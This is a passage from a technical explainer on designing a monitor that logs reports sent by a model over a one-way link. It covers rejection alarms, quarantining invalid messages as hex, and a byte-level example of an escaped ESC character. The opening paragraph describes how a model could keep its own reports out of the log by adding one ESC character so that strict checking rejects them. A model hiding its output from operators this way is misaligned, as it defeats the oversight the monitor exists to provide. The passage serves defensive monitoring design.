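Strict checking lets a sender keep its own messages out of the log. A model that adds one ESC character to a report gets the whole report rejected, and the operator may never learn what it contained. On a one-way link, the receiver can't ask for another copy, and a harmless software update on the sending side could cause every report to fail without the sender finding out. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when it rejects a message or when an expected report doesn't arrive.

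A monitor should keep the original bytes of invalid messages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises operators to quarantine data that fails security checks until someone has reviewed it. The monitor can keep these files away from its ordinary log viewers and give only investigators access. The files need a size limit, or a stream of invalid messages could fill the disk.

Saving the bytes in hexadecimal makes them safer to open, because the file then contains only digits and the letters A to F. It also preserves details that decoding destroys. In the rejected backup message, the investigator would find:

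```
5C 75 30 30 31 62
```

These bytes spell `\u001b` with one backslash. Correctly written serving software sends that only for a real ESC character. Two backslashes (`5C 5C`) would mean the model had written the six printable characters instead.
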